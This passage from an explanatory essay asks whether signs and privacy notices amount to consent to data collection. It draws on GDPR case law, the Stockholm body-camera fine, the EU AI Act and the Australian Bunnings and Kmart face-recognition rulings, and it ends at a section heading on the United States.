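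The argument depends on how large the minority is. Bakos and colleagues set out the seller's choice in a model, which is easiest to follow in its simplest case. Suppose informed shoppers buy only if the terms are good, and everyone else buys either way. The seller earns a profit *m* on each sale with bad terms, and good terms would cost it an extra *d* per sale. Good terms then pay only if

informed share of shoppers > *d* ÷ *m*

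If a seller makes $40 on each copy, and better terms would cost it $4 a copy, more than 10% of shoppers have to be informed. With only two informed shoppers in 1,000, the better terms would have to cost less than eight cents a copy. (These prices are invented too.)

In Schwartz and Wilde's example, the informed minority had to be 20% to 30% of shoppers, about a hundred times the share in the browsing records. Bakos and colleagues also estimated the cost to sellers of one real term that favours buyers, a promise of maintenance and support. Sellers would have made more money by losing every informed shopper than by offering the term, and this would probably still have been true with ten times as many informed shoppers.

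Careful readers also have to reject products with bad terms, and it seems that they don't. Marotta-Wurgler's *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* found that people who read a software licence were equally likely to buy the product whether or not its terms were one-sided. Making the licence more prominent had little effect on how many people read it. An earlier abstract of the study, quoted in Overlawyered's *Does disclosure matter?* (2010), gives the sample as 47,399 households and 81 software retailers.

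Defenders of the argument can reply that bad publicity disciplines companies even when hardly any customers read the terms. Bakos and colleagues accept that concern for reputation may partly restrain companies, and they found that shoppers were less likely to open the licences of larger companies, perhaps because they already trusted those companies. Public attention can matter, as New York Telephone found when it announced the sale of its customer listings, and one journalist who reads a policy and writes about it may do more good than thousands of customers who read it privately.

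But even if careful readers or journalists did keep terms fair, the other customers would not have agreed to them. They would have benefited from someone else checking the terms, as diners benefit from a kitchen inspection. The company could defend its use of their data by showing that the terms were fair, without claiming that these customers had accepted them.

### Do better notices work?

People spend more time on a notice when it is in front of them. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe an experiment, published by Steinfeld in 2016, in which 64 of the participants saw a link to a privacy statement beside a tick box. Almost 80% of them ticked the box without opening the link. Participants who saw the 451-word statement itself spent close to a minute on it, about half the time needed to read it.

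Shortening a policy saves readers little time if they still have to work out what its terms mean. McDonald and Cranor timed people as they searched a policy for answers to five questions. The longest of the six policies had almost seven times as many words as the shortest, but the median time for each was between 18 and 26 minutes.

Ma and colleagues' six designs were meant to help with this. Some highlighted the important terms or added plain explanations. Others slowed people down by splitting the policy into pages that stayed up for at least five seconds or by following it with seven illustrated slides. In three groups, parents who failed the quiz reviewed the material and tried again, and those who failed twice could not agree to the policy.

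| Design | Passed first time | Passed by the end | Found the process a burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 17% | No second try | 17% |
| Highlighting | 19% | No second try | 19% |
| Highlighting and explanations | 21% | 35% | 41% |
| Plain text, then slides | 42% | 54% | 31% |
| Highlighting, in timed sections | 31% | No second try | 24% |
| Highlighting and explanations, in timed sections | 15% | 44% | 44% |

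The evidence for the slides is weaker than the table suggests. No design was reliably better than plain text on the first try once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The only reliable difference was between the slides and the design in the last row. Parents who saw the slides had also met the key terms twice before the quiz, so repetition may have helped them more than the pictures did.

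Going over the material again helped, since 66% of those who retook the quiz improved their scores. But they knew which questions they had got wrong, which would have made the answers easier to find. Even with the slides and a second try, barely half the parents could answer five out of six questions about a children's app.

Video may appeal to people more than text. Obar and Gelb made four TikTok-style videos about AI and privacy and found that people in focus groups preferred clips of less than a minute to written policies. These results are preliminary and cover only what people liked. Viewers could enjoy a video and still misunderstand what a company does, so researchers would need to test their understanding, as Ma and colleagues did with parents.

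A shop can inform people more easily, because its notice can be as short as "We scan the face of everyone who enters", which most people who read it would understand. A shop could greatly improve its notice by putting words like these where customers look. Customers would then be informed, but someone who reads the sign and walks in to buy a loaf of bread has still not been asked whether they agree to the scan.

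A parent who passes the quiz and then chooses to agree has given very good evidence of informed consent, at least to the terms in the questions. But this is express consent and no longer relies on a posted notice, because the parent had to answer a request and had a separate option to decline. Other attempts to make a notice prove agreement will also end in express consent, because the proof comes from the person's answer.

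### Could software read the notices?

Software could remove most of the work of reading and responding to notices. A language model can read a long policy in seconds and pick out the parts that matter to its user, and some browsers can already send each site a standing request about data sharing. The most ambitious proposals would let an AI system decide on the user's behalf. They respond to a real problem, which *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) calls consent fatigue: people see so many requests that they stop paying attention.

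Kyi and colleagues nevertheless object to letting an AI agent decide. The agent may be inaccurate, or somebody may use it maliciously. To predict what its user would accept, it also needs a lot of data about them, which creates another privacy risk, and people may not know what it has inferred about them. The researchers would prefer to have randomly chosen assemblies of citizens study a proposed use of data and decide for everyone affected. The members could be much better informed than any individual website visitor. If their decision bound people outside the assembly, it would be because the procedure was fair, just as people are bound by a vote they lost.

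Whether an AI agent's acceptance of a privacy policy counts as its user's depends on what the user told it to do. If the user told it to accept any service that doesn't sell location data, the user has made a decision, and a company can fairly rely on an acceptance that follows that instruction, as it could if a human assistant had given it. If the agent only summarises the policy, the user is better informed but still has to decide whether to accept. If the agent accepts because it guesses from past behaviour that the user wouldn't mind, the user hasn't decided anything, and the company has only a prediction of consent, though it may be accurate.

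## What does European data protection law require besides a notice?

Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a company that relies on consent must be able to prove that people actively agreed. A prediction that they would agree does not count as consent. Most organisations that run cameras rely on another lawful basis, but they must still put up a sign because the duty to inform people applies whichever basis they use.

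### Agreeing takes an act of its own

The GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication" of a person's wishes, made by a statement or "a clear affirmative action". The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, applied much of this definition to a web page in *Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband eV v Planet49 GmbH* (2019).

Planet49, a German gaming company, ran an online prize draw in 2013. People entered their names and addresses, then saw two checkboxes. They had to tick the first, about marketing by sponsors, to take part. Planet49 had already ticked the second, which let it place cookies (small files that let a website recognise a browser) and track people's visits to advertisers' sites. A German appeal court accepted the second box because users would realise they could untick it and the text was clear enough. American judges reason similarly when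 they ask what a prudent user would have noticed.

The Court of Justice reasoned that a pre-ticked box cannot show consent, because a user who left it ticked might have agreed, but might also have skipped the text or never seen the box. Only active behaviour with a view to giving consent is enough, and the GDPR's preamble expressly rules out "silence, pre-ticked boxes or inactivity". The EU's cookie rules had already moved in this direction in 2009, when an amendment replaced users' right to refuse cookies with a requirement that they had "given" their consent.

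Some physical movements can count as consent. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, accepts swiping a bar on a screen, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EDPB Adopts Updated Consent Guidance* (2020). It also accepts waving in front of a smart camera, according to Inside Privacy's *Updated EDPB Guidelines on Consent and Implications for Cookies*. Scrolling down a page never counts because it is hard to distinguish from whatever else the user is doing, as A&L Goodbody's *EDPB issue updated guidelines on consent* (2020) explains. People don't normally wave at cameras while shopping, so a wave in answer to a clear request can signal agreement. Walking through a door, like scrolling, is too routine to do so.

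Under the EDPB's guidelines on video devices, adopted in January 2020, an organisation that wants to rely on consent must make sure that every person who enters the filmed area has given it. Entering a marked area, even through a special hallway or gate, is not a clear affirmative action unless it also meets all the ordinary conditions for consent. That exception could cover a gate that people use only because they want the system to scan them, if there is an ordinary gate beside it, but it doesn't cover a shop with one entrance and a sign.

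### Specific and informed

Planet49 also argued that people had consented to the cookies by pressing the button to enter the draw. The court disagreed because consent has to be specific, and pressing the button showed only that people wanted to enter the draw. This makes it very hard to get consent through a sign-in wrap, in which one click both completes an action and accepts the terms. An American retailer can bind customers to its terms with a clear sentence beside "Place order", but in Europe the same click would show only that the customer wanted the goods, and the retailer would need separate consent to tracking.

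For consent to be informed, people must be able to work out easily what will happen if they agree. For Planet49's advertising cookies, this included how long the cookies would operate and whether other companies could access them. A sign reading "Cameras in operation" would give people far too little information if software also analysed the pictures and passed the results to a supplier. The law doesn't require proof that each person understood, so a parent who failed a quiz on a privacy policy might still have given valid consent if the terms were clear.

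### Free to refuse

According to the GDPR's preamble, consent is not free if people cannot refuse it without detriment. That is much stricter than Simmons's philosophical test, which invalidates consent only when refusing would be "extremely detrimental". The GDPR also requires regulators and courts to take "utmost account" of whether a company makes its service conditional on consent to something the service doesn't need. In *Planet49*, the Court of Justice did not decide whether a company could require people to consent to marketing in order to enter a prize draw, because the German court had not asked. The EDPB, however, says that a visitor "is not presented with a genuine choice" when a website admits only people who accept unnecessary cookies (quoted in Manatt's *EDPB Updates Guidelines on Consent Under the GDPR*).

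Refusing is harder still when one company dominates the market. Meta collected information about what Facebook users did on other websites and apps and linked it to their accounts. In 2019 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, ordered Meta to stop doing this without users' consent. In Meta v. Bundeskartellamt (2023), the Court of Justice held that a dominant company can obtain valid consent, but that its dominance is an important factor in deciding whether users gave it freely. The company has to prove that they did. Users must be able to refuse particular uses of data that the service doesn't need and still use the service, so the company has to offer them an equivalent service without those uses, if necessary for an appropriate fee.

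A supermarket's sign lets shoppers either accept the scanning or leave. The ruling suggests that a shop with great local power would need to offer a third option, such as an entrance without cameras. The ruling protects people with little money least where it refers to a fee, because they may be unable to afford even a modest charge to avoid being tracked.

### Proof, withdrawal and explicit consent

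The Court of Justice held in Orange Romania (2020) that a signed contract is not always enough to prove consent. Orange, a mobile phone company, kept copies of customers' identity documents. Its contracts stated that customers had been informed of this and had agreed, and Orange pointed to the signed contracts when the Romanian regulator fined it. But sales staff might have ticked the consent box themselves before the customer signed. The contracts could also mislead customers about whether they could have a phone contract if they refused, and anyone who did refuse had to say so in an extra written form.

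A shop with a sign has much less evidence of consent than Orange had. According to the EDPB's video guidelines, cameras film an unknown number of people at once, so the operator will hardly ever be able to prove that each of them consented beforehand. Fox Rothschild's *Conducting Video Surveillance* (2019), a summary of the draft guidelines, reports that consent can be the basis for video surveillance only "in exceptional cases". One of the board's examples is an athlete who asks to be filmed doing individual exercises to improve technique. If the club decides to film the whole team, individual athletes may feel unable to refuse.

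People can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as giving it. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the idea that shoppers consent by walking into a shop. The equally easy way to withdraw would presumably be to walk out, but walking out doesn't tell the shop to stop using their pictures. Shoppers who change their minds inside would also have to pass more cameras to reach the exit.

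The GDPR prohibits using biometric data to identify people unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. The first exception is explicit consent, which is stricter than ordinary consent because the person must expressly state their agreement, for example by signing a form or answering "yes" to a question about the scanning. In one of the EDPB's examples, a hotel uses face recognition to alert its manager when a VIP arrives. The VIPs have all explicitly agreed, but the system has to scan every other guest to find them, so it is unlawful unless those guests have agreed too.

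The board also gives the example of a concert hall that uses face recognition at the door. The hall must provide a separate entrance without the system, where people can, for instance, scan a ticket, and the cameras must not capture anyone who chooses that entrance. This alternative must not cost more. A hall that scanned everybody and announced this above the payment button could satisfy all five of Simmons's conditions for tacit consent, but it would still fail under European law because buyers did nothing except buy a ticket and could refuse only by missing the concert.

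Even perfect consent doesn't release a company from its other duties. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2014) distinguishes rules that empower people, such as consent requirements, from rules that protect them regardless of what they agree to. For example, companies must always keep data secure and may not freely use it for new purposes. The work discusses the directive that preceded the GDPR, but the GDPR kept both kinds of rule.

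### Filming people without their consent

For cameras, the EDPB considers the likeliest lawful bases to be legitimate interests and a task carried out in the public interest, according to RPC's *New EDPB guidelines on processing personal data through video devices*. A public task needs a foundation in law, so it mainly suits public bodies, such as a city that has a statutory duty to keep order in a square. Private companies normally use legitimate interests, which requires them to show that:

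1. they, or somebody else, have a legitimate interest;
2. the use of personal data is necessary for that interest; and
3. the interests and rights of the people affected do not outweigh it.

The interest has to be real. According to an article on Mondaq, a legal news site, the draft guidelines required an operator to point to an existing problem, such as earlier robberies or local crime figures, before filming. At the second step, the operator has to consider whether something less intrusive would work. The third step depends on matters such as the size of the area, the number of people in it and what they can reasonably expect. RPC notes that people would usually not expect cameras in places like gyms and restaurants.

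A shop cannot create that expectation by putting up a sign. The EDPB's guidelines state that signs have no relevance to what people can objectively expect, so a warning at the entrance does not lower the protection of those who walk past it. Under California's law on confidential calls, by contrast, a caller who hears "this call may be recorded" loses the expectation on which the claim depends. The European rule is better for posted notices because without it an organisation could weaken people's rights by announcing that it would ignore them.

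In the Meta case, the Court of Justice held that a company can rely on legitimate interest as a legal basis for using personal data only if it has told users which interest it is pursuing. Notice is therefore one of the conditions for using the data, but it does not show that the use is necessary or fair.

People whose data an organisation uses on either of these bases have a right to object. The organisation must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons that override the person's interests, or needs the data for a legal claim. This protects people less than consent does, because they have to act and the organisation may still be allowed to continue. If a regulator rejects a shop's claim of consent but accepts its legitimate interest, the shop has to justify the scanning itself and can't just point out that customers walked in. Customers could still fairly complain that they have no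 more choice than before.

For biometric identification, the operator must pass the three steps and also qualify for one of the exceptions to the prohibition. Apart from explicit consent, the exception most relevant to security systems is substantial public interest, which must be laid down in EU or national law. A company's own policy does not meet that requirement.

### Cameras on Stockholm's ticket inspectors

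SL, the publicly owned company that runs public transport in Stockholm, began giving ticket inspectors body cameras in December 2018. Its two-month trial in the metro became permanent use across the whole network. *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2021), the decision on the case by the Swedish privacy regulator IMY, records that up to about 55 inspectors wore the cameras on weekdays.

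The cameras recorded pictures and sound throughout each shift and overwrote the material after one minute (originally two). If an inspector pressed a button, the camera saved the previous minute and kept recording. SL instructed inspectors to press it when somebody threatened them and whenever they issued a penalty fare. It wanted to prevent threats, document incidents and make sure it charged the right person. By its own account, about 90% of passengers showed identification when inspectors wore cameras, compared with about 60% when they didn't.

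SL did not claim that passengers had consented. At one point it told IMY that it planned to rely on its contract with them after changing its general terms, but in the end it relied on legitimate interests. IMY applied the three steps separately to each use of the cameras.

| Use of the camera | Legitimate interest? | Necessary? | Whose interests weigh more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording once a threat has begun | Yes | Yes | SL's, slightly |
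| Continuously storing the last minute, in case of a threat | Yes | Not for a whole minute | Passengers' |
| Recording to identify people who get a penalty fare | Yes | No | Passengers' |

Inspectors had reported 110 incidents in 2019 and 226 in the first eleven months of 2020. Most were insults and verbal threats, so a recording with sound could help establish what had happened. But IMY objected to storing the last minute of footage because this meant filming everybody an inspector passed, including children, though it would have accepted 15 seconds.

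The regulator was least persuaded by the use of video to identify people. SL issued about 30,000 penalty fares a year, but between January and November 2020 it dropped only 38 cases because of stolen identities. The pandemic had reduced the number of inspections, so a normal year would have produced more such cases, but they would still have been a small share of the total. Inspectors did not need a recording of a passenger who had shown a valid identity card, and a still photograph or something similar would have been enough for the others.

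SL's notice was inadequate too. At first SL informed only people who received a penalty fare, and the back-up paperwork for paying it mentioned film but not sound. SL later gave inspectors a badge seven centimetres across, with a picture of a camera and the words "Kroppskamera/Body Camera". IMY accepted that a badge can be part of a notice but found this one insufficient. Passengers might see it only when the camera was already filming them, and those in the background had little chance of seeing it. The badge didn't mention sound either. In IMY's *Unlawful use of body cams in Stockholm's public transport* (2021), a lawyer at the authority called this serious because passengers "cannot reasonably expect to have their conversations recorded".

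IMY wanted signs that people could read before entering an area where inspectors might film them, so that they could decide whether to go in. Many passengers would have little real choice, because they depend on the network to get to work or school, as IMY repeatedly points out in the same decision. A sign would still be useful to them, since someone who knows that an inspector's camera records sound can end a private phone call when the inspector enters the carriage.

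The regulator fined SL 16 million kronor, about €1.4 million. It imposed 4 million for storing the last minute of footage, 8 million for the recordings made to identify people and 4 million for the poor information, so a perfect notice would have reduced the fine by only a quarter.

### Who supplies the data when a camera films someone?

SL went to court, where the dispute about informing people concerned two articles of the GDPR. Article 13 applies when an organisation collects data from the person concerned, whom it must inform at that moment. Article 14 applies when it gets the data from somewhere else. It may then have up to a month to inform people, and need not inform them at all if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. Fritz and Pfleger (2025) write in *Cameras just became a transparency problem* that such exemptions have often served as "a safety valve" for complex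 or large-scale uses of data. A transport company that films thousands of strangers would find Article 14 easier to comply with.

The first court upheld the fine. As Celab Communications' *Body-worn cameras and legal considerations* (2026) explains, the administrative court of appeal then cancelled the part of the fine imposed for poor information, because it thought Article 13 did not apply. It thought the article's wording suggested that people must consciously do something before an organisation can be said to collect data from them. IMY disputed this in *Komplettering av överklagande*, its submission to Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court. That court asked the Court of Justice for an interpretation.

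On 18 December 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that Article 13 applies. The article's application depends on the source of the data, and an image of a passenger comes from the passenger, even if the passenger did nothing and was unaware of the recording. *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Information Duties for Body Cameras in Public Transport* (Pingen, 2026) reports the judges' concern that not applying Article 13 would allow organisations to collect data without immediate transparency and could enable hidden surveillance. The case then returned to the Swedish court for a decision on the fine.

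The ruling is consistent with *Planet49*. The company owes information to a passenger who merely stands on a platform, but standing there could not count as consent. Operators of systems that watch people going about their business therefore have the full duty to inform them and almost no prospect of relying on their consent.

### What has to be on the sign

The court also accepted that an organisation can give the information in layers. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *GDPR* (2025), a press release about the ruling, explains that a warning sign may carry the most important information, while the rest must be given in full somewhere easily accessible. The full list includes who is responsible and how to contact them, the purposes and lawful basis, who will receive the data, how long the organisation will keep it, and the right to ask for access or erasure. Layers are practical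 because nobody could read all this while walking through a station.

Organisations may put the reassuring information on the sign and the surprising information on a website. For example, SL's website eventually mentioned sound, but the badge still did not. Under the guidelines that IMY applied, the first layer should contain whatever affects people most and anything likely to surprise them. According to the EDPB's video guidelines, if a sign doesn't mention storage or sharing, people should be able to trust that the video is only being watched live. By the same reasoning, if software estimates customers' ages or recognises their faces, the sign itself should include that information.

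An adequate first layer for SL might read: "Ticket inspectors on this network wear cameras that record pictures and sound, to protect staff from threats. SL runs the cameras and deletes recordings after 15 seconds unless an inspector saves them. You can ask to see recordings of yourself. Details are on our website and at the ticket office."

### The AI Act's extra notices

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a notice for two kinds of system. Emotion recognition systems infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices. Biometric categorisation systems use such data to sort people into groups, for instance by age. Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use either kind have had to tell people clearly that it is operating, no later than when they are first exposed to it. The requirement does not cover systems that the law permits for detecting,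 preventing or investigating crime.

This rule would require a shop to tell customers if it used cameras to judge whether they looked pleased with a display. A system that only compares faces with a list of banned customers identifies people rather than categorising them, so the duty to inform them comes from the GDPR.

The AI Act bans some of these systems even if a notice is posted. Since 2 February 2025, it has forbidden employers and schools to use AI to infer the emotions of staff or students, except for medical or safety reasons. It has also banned systems that categorise individuals by their biometric data to infer such things as their race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. The GDPR still applies to systems the Act allows, so the shop that studies its customers' expressions would need a lawful basis even after putting up the sign.

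## Does a sign at a shop door make face scanning lawful?

Australia's Privacy Act, like the GDPR, treats biometric data more strictly than ordinary information. A company using automatic facial recognition needs people's consent unless an exception applies, and must separately take reasonable steps to notify them. In February 2026 a tribunal ruled that the hardware chain Bunnings had not needed its customers' consent but had told them too little about the scanning.

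### Four milliseconds

Bunnings kept a watchlist of a few hundred people, built from its own camera footage and images supplied by state police, according to Pinsent Masons' *Australian tribunal decision helps shape how businesses use facial recognition technology*. KWM's *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner* reports that if a customer matched nobody on the list, the system deleted their data after an average of 4.17 milliseconds. A small group of staff received alerts about matches.

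Bunnings argued that it did not "collect" anything from the customers who didn't match, because the process was so brief. The tribunal disagreed. It found that the data became a record by being in the computer's working memory, and that the company's purpose in taking the data mattered more than how long it kept it. If Bunnings had won this argument, the duties to ask and to inform would have applied to almost none of its customers.

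Squire Patton Boggs' *Bunnings v OAIC* describes the entrance notices as "slimline", which suggests they were easy to miss. Even the later notices mentioned the technology only in the phrase "may include facial recognition". Bunnings also displayed a privacy poster inside its stores, but it didn't mention face recognition.

### The regulator's objections

Carly Kind, Australia's Privacy Commissioner, ruled against Bunnings in October 2024. She found that it had scanned customers without getting their consent or properly telling them, had left the scanning out of its privacy policy, and had no adequate system for complying with the law. In the OAIC's *Bunnings breached Australians' privacy with facial recognition tool*, she accepted that the technology could help protect people from violence, but called it "the most intrusive option" because it affected everyone who came in.

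Kind also doubted that the system worked well enough. In *Facial recognition technology in retail settings after the Bunnings decision*, she points out that a face mask or balaclava can defeat it and that it can only recognise people already on the list, so it was relevant to only a small part of the danger the stores faced. HWL Ebsworth's *Smile* quotes her objection that the company gathered a "significant volume of personal information" to act against "a relatively small number of individuals".

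Bunnings (2024) said it would ask the Administrative Review Tribunal to reconsider the ruling. It maintained that its use of the technology "appropriately balanced" its privacy obligations and the need to protect people.

### Why Bunnings did not need consent

Bunnings did not claim that anyone had agreed to be scanned by walking past its "conditions of entry" notice. Neither Bunnings nor Kmart, a discount chain that Kind investigated over similar scanning, disputed that it had no consent, according to Kind, in *Is there a place for facial recognition in Australian society*. Bunnings relied instead on an exception for unlawful activity, which has two conditions:

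1. the company has reason to suspect unlawful activity, or serious misconduct, that relates to its business; and
2. it reasonably believes that collecting the information is necessary for it to take appropriate action.

The first condition was easy to meet because employees gave evidence of theft, threats and violence. The argument was about the second, and the tribunal took "necessary" to mean more than helpful or convenient, but less than essential. It also held that Bunnings did not have to prove that the scanning was necessary. Dowdle explains in *Facial recognition and privacy law in Australia* that the company only had to believe this on reasonable grounds, and that the tribunal thought Kind had put too much emphasis on objective necessity. Bunnings could therefore win even if other sensible people would have decided against face recognition.

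Accounts of the ruling differ on which exception applied. Most cite the one for unlawful activity, but Klimt, Brown and Suzuki (2026), in *Bunnings "wins" appeal on Facial Recognition Technology*, cite the one for serious threats to life, health or safety, which applies only where asking for consent would be unreasonable or impracticable. The difference hardly mattered to Bunnings, since both sides agreed it could not practicably ask every customer. It would matter to a business that could easily ask, because the unlawful-activity exception doesn't require it to seek consent.

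To decide whether Bunnings' belief was reasonable, the tribunal considered the same factors that Kind had used: suitability, alternatives and proportionality.

The tribunal's assessment of suitability depended largely on how it defined the problem. Kind had considered retail crime as a whole, including first-time offenders, whom the system could not recognise. The tribunal accepted Bunnings' narrower aim of dealing with known repeat offenders, which the system did well. Staff who received an alert could remove someone before anything happened, which led to fewer violent incidents than confronting people after they had stolen something or threatened somebody. The system also made staff feel safer.

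The tribunal considered alternatives such as guards and ordinary cameras, but security experts advised that nothing else available to Bunnings was likely to identify repeat offenders consistently. The stores were also unusually hard to protect because they were very large, had several entrances, let customers drive inside, and sold axes, drills and screwdrivers that anyone could use as weapons.

On proportionality, the OAIC's summary of the case cites company records of organised theft and serious abuse by repeat offenders, with staff in a Bunnings store facing threats or abuse at least every two to three days. The system's design limited the harm to everyone else. It deleted unmatched data almost at once, nobody could rebuild a face from a template, and hackers had little opportunity to steal anything. The tribunal still called the scanning a "significant intrusion" into privacy, but thought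 Bunnings was entitled to use it for this limited purpose. According to Holding Redlich's *Learnings from the Bunnings FRT appeal* (2026), the tribunal discussed whether the company had used a sledgehammer to crack a nut, and in effect decided that the problem was more serious and the technology less intrusive than Kind had thought.

### Why the signs still broke the law

The tribunal held that the word "may" in the notice did not positively tell customers that Bunnings was using face recognition on them. The notice also did not explain why the company was using it, or what would happen if the company could not collect a customer's information.

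Bunnings replied that more detailed notices were impracticable in stores with so many entrances, including some for vehicles. The tribunal expected more from a company of its size and resources. Bunnings also argued that describing the system in its privacy policy would tip off offenders. The tribunal answered that advance warning can deter them. This is a good answer for listed offenders who would stay away, because Bunnings would achieve its aim without scanning their faces, though others might come wearing masks.

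The company had also failed to carry out a formal privacy risk assessment before it started. The National Law Review reports that the tribunal dismissed the company's preparations as "random enquiries and actions".

A customer scanned in 2019 therefore had good grounds to complain that the company hadn't told her about the scanning, but not that it hadn't asked for her consent. A better sign would have fixed the lack of notice, but the company would still have needed the exception to scan her without consent.

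### Does the ruling make consent optional?

Margarita Vladimirova, who teaches law at Monash University, thinks the ruling weakens the foundations of privacy law. She argues in *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* that whether a company may collect biometric data now depends on its own needs and beliefs, and that the choice of the people affected "does not come into it". Consent would remain in the statute but matter little in practice, and the same reasoning could spread from shops to workplaces and schools.

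Vladimirova predicts that companies will need only "a risk-management narrative based on personal statements". That underestimates what Bunnings had to show. The company had crime records, expert evidence and a system designed to delete people's data almost immediately, and the tribunal considered its security problems significantly different from those of most retailers. Parliament had also written the exceptions into the Act long before this case. But Vladimirova is right that customers had no say. The reasonable-belief test gives a company some leeway in judging its own problems, and the people it scans don't get to present their side before the scanning starts.

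Pinsent Masons reports that privacy advocates are also concerned about people who end up on a watchlist without knowing it or having any way to challenge it. A sign at the door is little help to them, because they can learn from it that a list exists but not that they are on it. The OAIC now advises businesses to consider what steps they should take to notify people when adding them to such a database.

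A change in the law could address some of these criticisms. LSJ's *When is facial recognition technology lawful* notes that in 2023 the government committed to a new test of whether a use of personal information is "fair and reasonable", but has not yet introduced it.

Kind did not appeal. In a statement published by the OAIC, she told retailers to treat the decision as a useful case study "rather than a green light". The decision is still likely to influence other cases. According to KWM, the tribunal designated it a guidance decision, so most tribunal members must take it into account when the facts and issues are similar.

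### Kmart's clearer sign

Wesfarmers owns both Kmart and Bunnings, and Kmart's entrance notice was more straightforward than Bunnings's. It read, "This store has 24-hour CCTV coverage, which includes facial recognition technology." A shopper who saw it would at least know the technology was in use. Yet in August 2025, Kind (2025) found in *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into Kmart Australia Limited (Privacy)* that the company had scanned its customers unlawfully.

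Kmart used face recognition in 28 stores between June 2020 and July 2022 to catch people asking for refunds on goods they had not bought. The system took five or six pictures of each person at the entrance, and again if they came to the returns counter, and made a template from the best picture. If a customer had no receipt or the request otherwise looked suspicious, staff could find footage of them entering the store. Kmart therefore had to keep everybody's face on file for a time, including customers who never went to the returns counter. It also kept a database of people it suspected of refund fraud, which the stores shared.

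Kind was not satisfied that the sign meant customers had impliedly consented. She also found that Kmart had failed in its duty to notify them. In her view, it should at least have told people that it was scanning them to prevent refund fraud, what might happen if it could not collect their information, and where they could find out how to see and correct it. The sentence on the sign mentioned only the technology. Kmart could not confirm exactly when it had put up the notices. It dated them to 2021, but its first store had begun scanning in June 2020.

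Kmart relied on the same unlawful-activity exception as Bunnings. Kind accepted that refund fraud was unlawful and that the manager responsible genuinely believed the system was necessary, but she did not think this belief was reasonable. The technology could detect only some kinds of refund fraud, and not always reliably. Kmart could have moved the returns counter to the entrance, tagged its goods electronically or insisted on proof of purchase. It had no record of comparing such options before it started, although a group policy required it to. The value of the fraud prevented was small, while the system had captured the faces of at least tens of thousands of people, nearly all of them under no suspicion.

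The alternatives have drawbacks too. Kmart began requiring proof of purchase for change-of-mind returns in August 2024. Between then and March 2025, threatening incidents over refunds rose by 85%, compared with 28% for other threatening incidents, according to a company statement in iTnews' *Kmart Australia's use of facial recognition breached privacy*. This is a serious point in Kmart's favour, though the figures don't show how many of the incidents face recognition would have prevented. Kind answered that customers may become aggressive whichever method staff use to refuse a refund.

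| | Bunnings | Kmart |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Keep out known offenders | Detect refund fraud |
| Wording on the sign | "may include facial recognition" | "includes facial recognition technology" |
| What happened to unmatched faces | Deletion within milliseconds | Storage for a limited period |
| Did customers consent? | No | No |
| Was the notice adequate? | No | No |
| Could it scan without consent? | Yes, according to the tribunal | No, according to the Commissioner |

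Kmart had the clearer sign but the weaker case for scanning. The important differences were why each company wanted the technology and what it did with the faces of innocent people.

The tribunal is now reviewing the Kmart ruling and has scheduled hearings for early 2027, according to the OAIC. Kmart can argue that Kind again demanded too much, since she decided its case before the tribunal corrected her approach to Bunnings. But Kmart will have to explain why it stored so many faces, and the fraud it faced mainly caused financial losses, even if some fraudsters were violent.

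The result may also depend on how the tribunal describes what Kmart was trying to do. Kmart wanted the "appropriate action" for which it needed the data to include checking whether a customer was on its list. Kind rejected this as circular, because if the action is looking up somebody's face, only face recognition will do, and the exception would always apply. She therefore asked what was necessary to detect and prevent fraudulent returns, which allowed her to consider receipts and a relocated counter as alternatives.

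One could make a similar but weaker objection to the Bunnings ruling, where the tribunal defined the problem as repeat offending by known people and then found that no other method could identify them as well as face recognition. The objection is weaker because keeping violent people out of a store is a goal that makes sense without face recognition, and a guard with photographs could pursue it too, if less effectively.

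### What would count as consent in a shop

The OAIC revised its guidance in July 2026 to reflect the Bunnings ruling, but still advises that a sign alone will not generally show consent. Its main reason is that biometric data is sensitive and a sign is unlikely to satisfy all four elements of consent. A sign may inform customers who read it, but it doesn't show that they had a genuine choice or agreed to this particular use, and a young child or someone who reads no English may not understand it. The guidance also warns against relying on implied consent for sensitive information, because misuse can humiliate or otherwise harm people.

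Public opinion makes it harder still to treat walking in as agreement. In the regulator's surveys, the share of Australians who consider face recognition one of the biggest privacy risks rose from 27% in 2023 to 45% in 2026. Only 3% thought it fair and reasonable for retailers to require biometric information from people using their services, a figure that Kind cited in 2024. The question was about fairness, so it doesn't measure how many people would refuse if a shop asked them. But a retailer that infers consent from people walking in has to explain why so few Australians consider the practice fair.

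*Bunnings and beyond* (2026), published by the law firm Holding Redlich the day after the guidance, argues that if Bunnings had informed people adequately, it might have been able to show that "consent could have been inferred". The Privacy Act recognises implied consent, and the guidance says only that businesses should "generally" not rely on it here. The case did not really test this argument, because Bunnings did not claim to have consent. But a shop that relied on implied consent would need evidence that its customers read the sign, understood it and felt free to leave, and few shops are likely to have any.

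Consent is more realistic when a business can contact people before they arrive. The OAIC suggests that a venue could ask for consent when customers book or take out a membership. It also suggests that businesses should consider whether people who refuse have an alternative that doesn't disadvantage them.

But even valid consent is not enough in Australia, because the collection must also be reasonably necessary for what the organisation does. For example, a gym that scans faces at the door only because it is slightly quicker than swiping a card might be breaking the law, even if every member has signed a form agreeing to the scans. The OAIC warns that a business should not treat the technology as necessary just because it is convenient or affordable.

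Parliament can also make face scanning lawful by statute. South Australia requires venues licensed for more than 30 gaming machines to use face recognition to keep out people barred from gambling. These venues don't need consent because the statute authorises the scanning, and the sign is there to tell visitors about it.

### What a sign achieves in the United States

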